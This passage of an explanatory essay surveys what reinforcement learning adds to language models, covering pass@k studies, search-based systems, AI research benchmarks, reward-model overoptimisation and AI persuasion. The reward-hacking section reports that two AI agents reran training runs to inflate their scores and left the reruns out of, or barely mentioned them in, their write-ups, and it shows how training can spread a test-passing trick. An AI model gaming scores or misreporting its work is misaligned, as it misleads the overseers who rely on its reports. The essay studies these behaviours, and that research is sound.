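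R1-Zero gives the clearest measurement of what reinforcement learning does, because it has the same design and pretraining as its base model. Reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from 15.6% to over 70%, whether by creating a new ability or by making an existing one more reliable. Pretraining still mattered, because the gain depends heavily on the model that reinforcement learning starts from. When DeepSeek gave similar training to a much smaller base model, with 32 billion parameters instead of 671 billion, that model reached only 47%. It reached 72.6% when the researchers instead trained it to imitate R1's solutions, so a weak model can gain more from copying a strong one than from reinforcement learning.

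Using more computation when answering also improves results a lot. Taking the most common of many answers raised R1-Zero's score to 86.7% with no further training. AlphaProof's three days and OpenAI's 10,000 agents are much larger examples of computation at answer time, although AlphaProof was partly training during those days, so learning and search aren't fully separate.

Nobody has published an experiment that separates these causes for the theorems. A laboratory could separate them by giving the base model behind the October release the same 4,000 problems, prompts and computing time, and counting how many problems it solved.

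## Does reinforcement learning give a language model new abilities?

A gain like R1-Zero's on the AIME has two possible explanations. Training may have taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Or the base model may already have solved them occasionally, and training only made the right answers more frequent. If the second explanation accounts for the whole gain, reinforcement learning makes language models more reliable but can't take them past what pretraining gave them, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go entirely through reinforcement learning.

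### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers try to tell these explanations apart with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each 2% of the time. After training, the model solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other.

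| Attempts (k) | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 34 | 49.7% | 50% |
| 100 | 87% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model is more than 20 times as good as the base model. The two perform equally well at about 34 attempts, and with 256 attempts the trained model solves half as many problems as the base model.

The true value of p is unknown, so researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that at least one of k answers drawn from the n is correct. That chance is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If one of four answers is correct, half of the possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%.

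### Where base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare open models before and after reinforcement learning. The largest k ranged from 128 to 1,024, depending on the test.

| Task | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Six, from school word problems to the 2024 AIME |
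| Programming | Qwen2.5 (7 billion), a 14-billion-parameter model taught by R1 | Three |
| Mathematics with pictures | Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) | Two |

The trained models did better on a single attempt, but once k reached the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Even a trained model that led by nearly 30 points on the AIME at k = 1 fell behind as k increased.

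The lists of solved problems show the same thing. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME set, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also checked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. On the two AIME problems they tested, it was about as likely to write them as the solutions it most tends to produce itself. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised then, stays within the base model's range. Imitating a stronger teacher could widen that range. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions beat its base model whether the two were given few or many attempts per problem.

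In a later conference talk, Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern for Magistral Medium, a much stronger model trained purely by reinforcement learning.

Some of the detailed results are less one-sided than the conclusion, and suggest no clear gain from the training rather than a loss. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model with six different algorithms and tested each version at k = 256. On 821 contest problems that the model hadn't trained on, the base model scored 69.1% and the six trained versions scored between 67.0% and 69.7%. On an easier set, all six scored slightly higher than the base model.

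### How training loses rare solutions

The drop in pass@256 is clearer with longer training. After 150 steps with GRPO, the model's single-attempt score on the 821 problems rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.3%. Another 300 steps raised the single-attempt score by about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4.

Reinforcement learning should narrow a model's range of solutions somewhat, because making one solution more likely makes others less likely, and a correct but unusual method can almost disappear. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to restore the lost variety, but this closed only part of the gap.

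They also suggest why language differs from Go. A Go program can start from random play and still win some games. With language, there are so many possible texts that almost any text the base model is unlikely to write is nonsense and gets no reward. Training therefore mostly strengthens what the base model already tends to write.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) shows that a model can learn to solve new problems even when the total number it can solve stays flat. The paper tracked individual problems and found that training made some previously unsolved ones solvable within 256 attempts, while others stopped being solvable. As training went on, these losses offset more and more of the gains.

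The same study then sorted problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded, and trained on one group at a time. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult tests. Presumably some later attempts succeeded, because training has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. Training on problems that the model already solved more often could lower pass@256. So part of the narrowing seems to come from too much practice on familiar problems.

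### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model that makes educated guesses should do better, even if it cannot solve the problem.

For this reason, Wen, Liu and colleagues proposed a stricter measure in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). This measure counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The 2025 result is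 better evidence because the base model's training data predates that contest.

The training rewarded only final answers, but such training can still favour sound reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20% of the time. Attempts with sound reasoning then receive a higher average reward than the group as a whole, so GRPO makes them more likely. Wen and colleagues proved this for a simplified version of GRPO.

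The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems and answers in varied forms, whereas its training had used mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The measure also relies on another AI model to judge the reasoning, though the researchers had it judge each solution several times and checked some of its judgments by hand.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read some of the solutions themselves. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems that a base model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. Among the hardest AIME problems, they found a sound solution for five of the six clear cases. Lucky guesses are also an unlikely explanation in programming, where an answer has to pass every test. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the base models' recovery on the AIME, but not the whole pattern.

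### Longer training and larger models

The narrowing might also result from training too briefly on too few kinds of problem, as Mingjie Liu and colleagues suggested in their 2025 project, ProRL. They trained for longer and reported that this expands what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss on pass@k, so ProRL is weaker evidence against Yue and colleagues than its main claim suggests.

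*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) provides evidence for both sides. After training seemed to have levelled off, the researchers restarted it for another 2,000 steps, and accuracy rose from 30% to 41%. They also examined 29 school-level problems that a small base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. With ordinary sampling, the base model solved each one within 64 attempts, and its average success rate on them was 24%. The researchers concluded that short training mainly teaches a model to lay out its work in a usable form, while longer training can modestly improve its reasoning.

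Most of these experiments used small models. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a base model with a trillion parameters, using 320 GPUs. They describe an early "discovery" phase, in which the range of problems the model could solve grew, followed by a long "sharpening" phase, in which it became more reliable within that range. If this is right, a comparison late in training could miss when the new abilities appeared.

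The size of the base model mattered a lot. After the first stage of training, the trillion-parameter model scored 84% on the 2026 AIME, while a related model with 104 billion parameters scored 65%. Tang and colleagues think a larger model has more knowledge to draw on when it explores. They also describe discovery as unlocking "dormant" pathways, so even they don't claim that training created the new abilities from nothing.

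### Combining known skills

A new ability can be a new combination of old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with functions that transform strings of letters. They invented the functions for the experiment, so the model couldn't have learned them from internet text. One function might double every letter and another might reverse the string. Applying them in that order turns "abc" into "aabbcc" and then "ccbbaa".

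The model first learned the individual functions by imitation. Reinforcement learning on single functions made it better at those, but it still failed to combine them. But when the training problems included simple combinations, the model learned to handle longer ones. Yuan and colleagues report that this skill carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. They argue that the pessimistic results come from tests on which the base model already does well when given many attempts, so pass@k has little room to rise.

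*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter condition. Its model had to solve chains of small algebra problems, using each result in the next problem. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped a lot if the model had earlier imitated examples with two. Without those examples, it didn't help at all, even though the model could solve each problem separately. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models also saw some combinations during imitation, and reinforcement learning then improved their results on unseen ones.

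In ordinary mathematics, training a model on separate skills has rarely taught it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two skills after reinforcement learning, yet almost always failed when a problem required both. Training on combinations worked better in *Composition-RL* (2026), where adding two-part problems to the training raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. These are average scores per attempt, so they don't establish whether the base models could have solved the same problems with more attempts.

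*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* addresses that question using a small artificial language, so the researchers knew all the pretraining data. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved, even when the pretrained version was given far more attempts.

Skills also combine more easily in some ways than in others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. Training helped the models with longer puzzles and with solutions of unfamiliar structure, but they remained unreliable when the solution nested its later steps inside one another, as in 3 + (4 × (9 − 2)).

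### Small gains at every step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that a model may become able to do a long task just by getting better at each step. If a task has five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it completes the task 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. If training raises each step to 70%, it completes the task 0.7⁵ = 17% of the time, about 70 times as often.

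To test this, they invented problems in four algebraic systems, trained models on 12,800 single-step exercises, and tested them on tasks with two to five steps. The base models had failed some of these tasks in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of those tasks at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. However, some single-step skills got worse, especially in the Llama and Gemma models.

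This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, whose model didn't learn to combine functions by practising them one at a time. The results may differ because the models in the algebra experiment already knew from ordinary arithmetic how to work through a long expression, and only had to learn to do each step reliably.

Failing a task 128 times also doesn't prove that a model can't do it. A model with a 0.24% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 128 about 73% of the time. With 1,024 attempts, it would fail them all only 8% of the time. The rise to 60% is a large improvement either way, but the base models probably had a very small chance of solving some of these tasks.

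### Problems just beyond the model's reach

The most controlled evidence comes from *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, by Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025). They trained a tiny model (100 million parameters) from scratch on arithmetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky answers.

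On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems. It also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost always failed. The largest gain was 42%. The researchers found that training works best on problems slightly too hard for the base model to solve reliably.

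Reinforcement learning also worked only if the model had seen enough of a word problem's setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, during pretraining. When a setting made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, even if only in very simple problems, reinforcement learning could teach the model to solve hard problems in that setting, but at 0.1% or less it couldn't.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to real mathematics problems, using five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the limit of its ability. They then trained the model to imitate 20 to 43 of a stronger model's worked solutions to problems near that limit, and followed this with reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.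 They repeated this cycle three times.

The curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases, a base model had failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. After training with the curriculum, the model solved the problem in 226 of those cases. In 38 other cases, the model could no longer solve a problem it had solved before.

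This doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone, because a stronger teacher supplied some of the solutions. The average for ordinary reinforcement learning also combines very different results, from a loss of 18 points on one test to a gain of 24 on another. Some of the starting scores look too low. One of the five base models solved only 17% of the 2024 AIME problems in 256 attempts, yet Wen and colleagues considered the same model good enough to judge other models' AIME solutions. The test conditions may have lowered its score, in which case part of the later gain could come from learning to answer in the expected form.

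### Does one success in thousands count as an ability?

In practice, the answer depends on whether someone can check the results. If a model writes one valid proof in 1,000 attempts, a proof checker will find it, so the user needs only enough computation to run the attempts and the checks. A user with no such check gets little from one correct answer among 999 wrong ones. For that user, training that makes the correct answer the usual one is a large gain, even if the model could already produce it.

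Pass@k has a deeper problem as a test of what a model can do in principle. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce every solution. Before training, AlphaGo Zero's random network likewise gave some probability to every legal move, including those it later used to beat the best programs, but nobody would say that it could already play Go. Saying that a base model can already solve a problem is only meaningful with a realistic limit on the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues recognise this, and argue that their limits of 128 to 1,024 attempts are realistic.

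The limit matters more in long tasks. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 99%, and one mistake ruins the whole task.

| Steps | At 90% per step | At 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 100 | 1 in 38,000 | 37% |
| 200 | 1 in 1.4 billion | 13% |

On a five-step problem, training has only made the model more reliable. On a 200-step problem, the base model would need impractically many attempts to succeed even once, so the trained model can do something that the base model in practice can't, though it has learned no new kind of step. The calculation exaggerates the effect somewhat, because real models can notice and fix mistakes. It also doesn't apply to problems that need an idea the base model would never produce.

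### Which findings conflict?

Many of these studies measured different things. Yue and colleagues mostly tested familiar kinds of mathematics and programming, and found little or no gain at high k. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found the same on problems like those in pretraining, but found gains on longer problems. Wen and colleagues reproduced the original pass@k curves, but disagree with Yue and colleagues about how much of the base model's score comes from sound reasoning.

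Other findings do conflict. Practice on single steps was enough for the model to do longer tasks in the algebra experiment, but not in Yuan and colleagues' experiment or in *OMEGA*. Yuan and colleagues' model learned to combine functions during reinforcement learning, while the model in *Select and Improve* first needed examples to imitate. Longer training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve in one project and reportedly widened it in another. The models, tasks and amounts of training all differed, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

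On balance, reinforcement learning can give a language model abilities that its base model lacks in practice. It seems to do this mainly by combining skills and making them more reliable, and it needs problems that the model can already solve occasionally. Ordinary training on familiar problems mostly improves reliability.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the strongest models. Wen and colleagues note that most published studies stop at 32 billion parameters, and the algebra experiment used only 100 training steps. *Ring-Zero* is much larger, but the leading laboratories have far bigger budgets. In their talk, Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to reinforcement learning as the open-source community practised it. It therefore does not establish what reinforcement learning did in the models that proved theorems in 2026.

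## When is reinforcement learning unnecessary, and when is it not enough?

Reinforcement learning is unnecessary when a program can calculate better answers than people, or can learn from measurements that don't depend on human skill. It is not enough when the score is wrong, when each trial is slow and expensive, or when the system never succeeds to begin with. Which case applies depends mostly on where the training signal comes from.

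| Source of the signal | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's judgement | Copying club players' moves | Maximising predicted human approval | People's mistakes |
| Measurements of the world | Protein structures, weather | Robots practising on real objects | Cost and noise of measuring |
| Computation | Deep Blue, AlphaEvolve | AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero | Whether the program computes the right thing |

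### Superhuman chess by calculation

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, 3½–2½ in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored the positions it reached with an evaluation function, a formula that added up features such as material and king safety. Chess experts chose the features, and IBM's team set many of their weights by analysing thousands of master games. The program worked backwards from the scores, assuming that each side would play its best move.

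Search lets such a program play better than the people who wrote its rules. Suppose the formula contains only the rule that a queen is worth more than a pawn. A club player may take a pawn without noticing that doing so loses the queen four moves later. The program looks ahead to the position where the queen is gone, and even with its crude formula it rejects the capture. The computer chess specialists David Levy and Monty Newborn estimate that each extra half-move of lookahead adds 50 to 70 Elo points.

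Stockfish took the same approach much further. In 2014, before it used any neural network, it beat Hikaru Nakamura, then rated fifth in the world, 3–1. Nakamura had help from another chess program in two of the games and started a pawn up in the other two. Four games is a small sample, but these advantages make the result more convincing.

Stockfish's developers use trial and error. Volunteers propose changes to the code, and a testing system keeps a change only if the new version does better over tens of thousands of games. Reinforcement learning also selects changes by their results, but in Stockfish's case people think of the changes.

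In 2020, Stockfish gained a neural network that evaluates positions. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network was trained on the evaluations of millions of positions after a moderately deep search. These computed labels were better than the program's instant judgements because search had already corrected some errors. In 60,000 fast games against the old version, the new version won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo points.

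Recent versions of Stockfish are less clear examples of doing without reinforcement learning. In 2021, the Stockfish team added billions of positions to the training data for version 14, all evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, a self-taught program modelled on AlphaZero. Leela had beaten Stockfish in two finals of the main computer championship, but Stockfish has won every season since. Reinforcement learning wasn't needed for superhuman chess, though it has probably helped make the best program stronger.

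### Why measurements don't stop at human skill

A weather model can learn from forecasters' predictions or from thermometer readings. If forecasters tend to predict 2 degrees too warm on clear nights, a model trained on their predictions learns the same error, while a model trained on the readings doesn't.

The usual training objective for such a task is the squared error, (f(x) − y)², where x is the input, f(x) the network's prediction and y the label. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the prediction that minimises it is the average label for each input. If each label is the true value t(x) plus random noise that averages zero, the noise cancels out:

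f(x) = average of y given x = t(x)

A network trained on thermometer readings that may be off by a degree on any one night can be more accurate than the individual readings, as long as the thermometer isn't consistently wrong in one direction. But if the labels come from people who share a bias b(x), the best possible network predicts t(x) + b(x) rather than the true value t(x). A chess program that imitates club players is limited in the same way.

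DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned in this way to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Its main training data were about 170,000 structures determined by laboratory methods such as X-ray crystallography. In a 2020 blind test on newly measured proteins, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and scientists usually regard about 90 as comparable with a laboratory result. Biologists can't work out most structures from the sequence by eye, so training it to copy their guesses would have been of little use.

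GraphCast, a DeepMind weather model from 2023, was trained on 39 years of past weather data. It beat the leading physics-based forecasting system, run by a European weather centre, on 90% of 1,380 test measures. The centre had used a physics model to fill gaps between observations in the training data, but reconstructing past weather is easier than forecasting future weather.

Reinforcement learning would waste information on problems like predicting protein structures. A measured structure gives the correct position of every atom that the experiment could locate, whereas a reward is a single number rating a guess. Supervised learning, which trains on correct answers, is the better choice when measurements provide those answers. It is less useful when a system must choose actions whose results nobody has measured, such as which new protein to build as a drug.

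### Evolving a program instead of training a network

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for better computer programs by a form of evolution. It needs a starting program and an automatic test that scores any version of it. A language model suggests a change, the test scores the new version, and the system keeps promising versions to include when it prompts the model for more changes. The language model doesn't change during the search.

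AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method needs 64, and the previous best method for complex numbers, which dates from 1969, needs 49. The language models that suggested changes had probably been trained partly with reinforcement learning, but AlphaEvolve did not use reinforcement learning to find the method.

AlphaEvolve and reinforcement learning both need a reliable score and many attempts. Reinforcement learning stores what it learns in a neural network, which is useful for solving many similar problems. Someone who wants one excellent program doesn't need a trained network and can keep only the best version AlphaEvolve finds.

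The two approaches can also be combined. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes TTT-Discover, a method from January 2026 that keeps training a language model while it works on a problem. The method improved a low-level routine used in AlphaFold by more than 15% over the best human versions. The engineers who set the task described its strategy as "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

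The same essay discusses a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI systems helped with four recent improvements in the contest. The essay lists Muon, a training method that people invented in 2024, among the deeper contributions. Muon cut the training time by 21%. A clear score that can be measured quickly seems to be enough for AI systems to find improvements, but not necessarily the deepest ones.

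### AI research as a slow and noisy test

Researchers can improve AI training partly by training models with new methods and measuring how well the models do. But each trial is expensive, and two runs of the same method give somewhat different results.

Suppose the results of identical runs vary with a standard deviation σ, and a new method improves the average by δ. To make the improvement twice as large as its standard error, a researcher needs about

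n = 8σ²/δ²

runs of each method. An improvement half as large as the noise takes 32 runs of the old method and 32 of the new one. A chess program can play that many games in seconds, but 64 training runs may take weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test of whether AI agents can do a whole project of this kind. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked for a new training method that would beat a strong baseline. The test compared the results with SDPO, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came out too recently for either model to have seen it, and neither had internet access.

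Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Fable 5's didn't improve on the baseline. Sol's share is 35% on a generous reading, but its method slowed training a lot, and the 15% figure compares results after equal running time. Sol also seems to have adapted earlier methods it knew.

Newer models that had probably read about SDPO did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble making a known idea work, as well as coming up with it in the first place.

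This is only one research problem, but other tests gave similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents spent six days on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work.

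Progress is fast enough that these results may not last. Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have done far worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation group METR reached a similar view in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they also argue that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Reward hacking

When Sol and Fable 5 couldn't find a real improvement, both repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation, which made their results look better than they were. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will be about 1.5 points above its true average.

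Their transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its own. Owen and Bye say this was likely reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the people who set the score didn't intend. They are unsure how much of it was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

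Reinforcement learning can teach a system to do this. Suppose a coding model's honest attempts solve 30% of problems, but in 1% of attempts it instead uses a trick that passes the tests 90% of the time without solving the problem. The average reward is 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.306. The trick's average reward of 0.9 is far above this, and the honest attempts' 0.3 is slightly below it. With the same update rule as in the example with three actions, the trick goes from 1% of attempts to half of them after about 90 updates. The average score doubles, while the share of problems the model actually solves falls by half.

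Automatic tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding test, are broken. Training on such tasks could discourage correct programs and reward faulty ones. Proof checkers like the one AlphaProof used are much more reliable, though people still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant.

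Researchers are still working out how to predict which traits training will strengthen. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common. The method is meant to let researchers remove the cause of a bad trait instead of looking for the trait afterwards.

### Too much of a learned reward

Many tasks have no automatic test, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict what people will approve of. Training a language model to score highly on the reward model is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model's predictions are imperfect, and a system that searches hard for high scores will also find answers that the reward model overrates.

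Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

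They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was to sample n answers and keep the one that the small reward model liked best. For the second method, the true score R followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β measures how quickly the small model's errors offset that improvement. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

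| Answers sampled (n) | d | True score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

With these values, choosing from 10,000 answers is slightly worse than choosing from 10. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak and delayed the decline.

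Part of the reason is that the reward model probably overrates the answer it scores highest. If true quality and the model's errors vary equally and independently, about half of that answer's apparent advantage is error. This alone would only make the gains smaller than they look. True quality falls only if the reward model makes worse errors on unusual answers, which is plausible because it was trained on few of them.

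The large reward model only approximated human preferences, so the experiment doesn't establish when real users would notice a decline. But it explains why developers often stop this kind of training early or penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point. AlphaGo Zero didn't need such a limit, because the rules of Go define a win exactly.

### Right answers that don't depend on the reasoning

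A reward for correct answers is harder to exploit, but it depends only on the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, April 2026) tested what happens to a model's written reasoning when only the answer earns a reward.

They measured how much the answer depended on the reasoning by cutting the reasoning short. If p_k is the probability that the model gives to its final answer after the first k tokens of reasoning, and T is the full length, their measure is

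CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning. JS is a standard measure of how different two probabilities are, and it is zero when they are equal. If a model is 90% sure of its answer before it writes anything and stays at 90% throughout, its CIR is zero, which means the reasoning made no difference. A second measure was whether another AI model could work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question.

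Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle. Accuracy improved, but the reasoning had less effect on the answer for 19 of the 40 kinds and became less informative to another model for 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

On many of these puzzles, the model didn't need to write out any reasoning. Where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately was about as accurate as one trained to reason first. Where at least one measure stayed high, the model trained to reason first scored about 18 points higher. If the written steps don't help the model reach the answer, rewarding correct answers doesn't favor better steps.

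Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that the same kind of reward favoured sound reasoning in contest mathematics. The results are compatible because a small model can rarely guess its way through a contest problem, while it may learn a shortcut for rotating a table of numbers. The two groups also measured different properties of the reasoning, which can be sound even if the model didn't rely on it.

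Two remedies worked in these experiments. One was to train the model, before reinforcement learning, to imitate a stronger model's worked explanations on eight of the worst puzzles. With 64 examples, CIR after reinforcement learning was around 0.4 instead of 0.05, and accuracy also improved. The other was to add either measure to the reward, which made the reasoning more useful without lowering accuracy. On puzzles that the model could almost never solve, this didn't reliably improve accuracy, but it still encouraged reasoning with more concrete, checkable steps.

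### Rewards for work that is hard to check

Some tasks have a checkable answer but also require judgement along the way. Two doctors may reach the same correct diagnosis, for example, even though one reasoned better than the other. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu et al., 2026) ranks a model's attempts first by whether the answer is correct and then by a learned score for the reasoning.

With G attempts at a question, the attempt ranked ρ gets the advantage

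A = 2 − 4(ρ − 1)/(G − 1)

Six attempts therefore get 2, 1.2, 0.4, −0.4, −1.2 and −2. If three are correct but a wrong one has the highest learned score, the wrong one ranks fourth, behind the three correct ones. It gets −0.4, so training makes it less likely. Ranking by the learned score alone would have given it 2, and training would have reinforced it more than any other attempt. A system can still exploit the learned score, but never by giving a wrong answer in place of a correct one.

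On medical exam questions, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 60.0% before training, 62.7% after training on correctness alone, and 65.2% after training with the combined ranking. On judging whether clinical trials had flaws that could bias their results, it scored 57.7% with correctness alone and 59.5% with the combined ranking. Another method, which automatically checked each reasoning step, reached 60.8% on that task. Learned judgement seems to help, but less than additional checks where these are possible.

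Pronesti and colleagues also applied the method to open-ended medical questions, using rubrics that list the points a good answer should include. Grading an answer against a rubric is easier than judging it as a whole, but someone has to know in advance what a good answer contains. It is easy enough to write a rubric for treating asthma, but not for a scientific theory that nobody has thought of. A superhuman system would be most useful for developing such theories and for similar work.

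If people can't tell good work from bad, a reward based on their approval trains a system to produce work that looks good. More training makes this worse, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

### Persuasion, where responses are easy to measure

Persuasion is much easier to score than research. Researchers can ask people how strongly they agree with a policy before and after a 15-minute chat with a persuader.

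*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that compared AI with human persuaders. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and could win up to £1,000. The table shows the change in agreement compared with people who chatted about something unrelated.

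| Persuader | Change in agreement (percentage points) | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then had eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This reduced the AI's lead but didn't remove it. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Talking to the AI increased donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity.

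Much of the advantage seems to come from speed. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, so it was superhuman only when it could write faster than anyone can type. The effects also faded among people who answered again five to ten months later, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI and from 7.3 to 0.4 for the human persuaders.

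The researchers gave commercial models written instructions to use facts and evidence. They didn't train the models to persuade, so this result isn't evidence about reinforcement learning.

An earlier project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), did test a learned reward. It trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 replies and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two open models. Training the same models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations added 0.3 points, which could have been chance.

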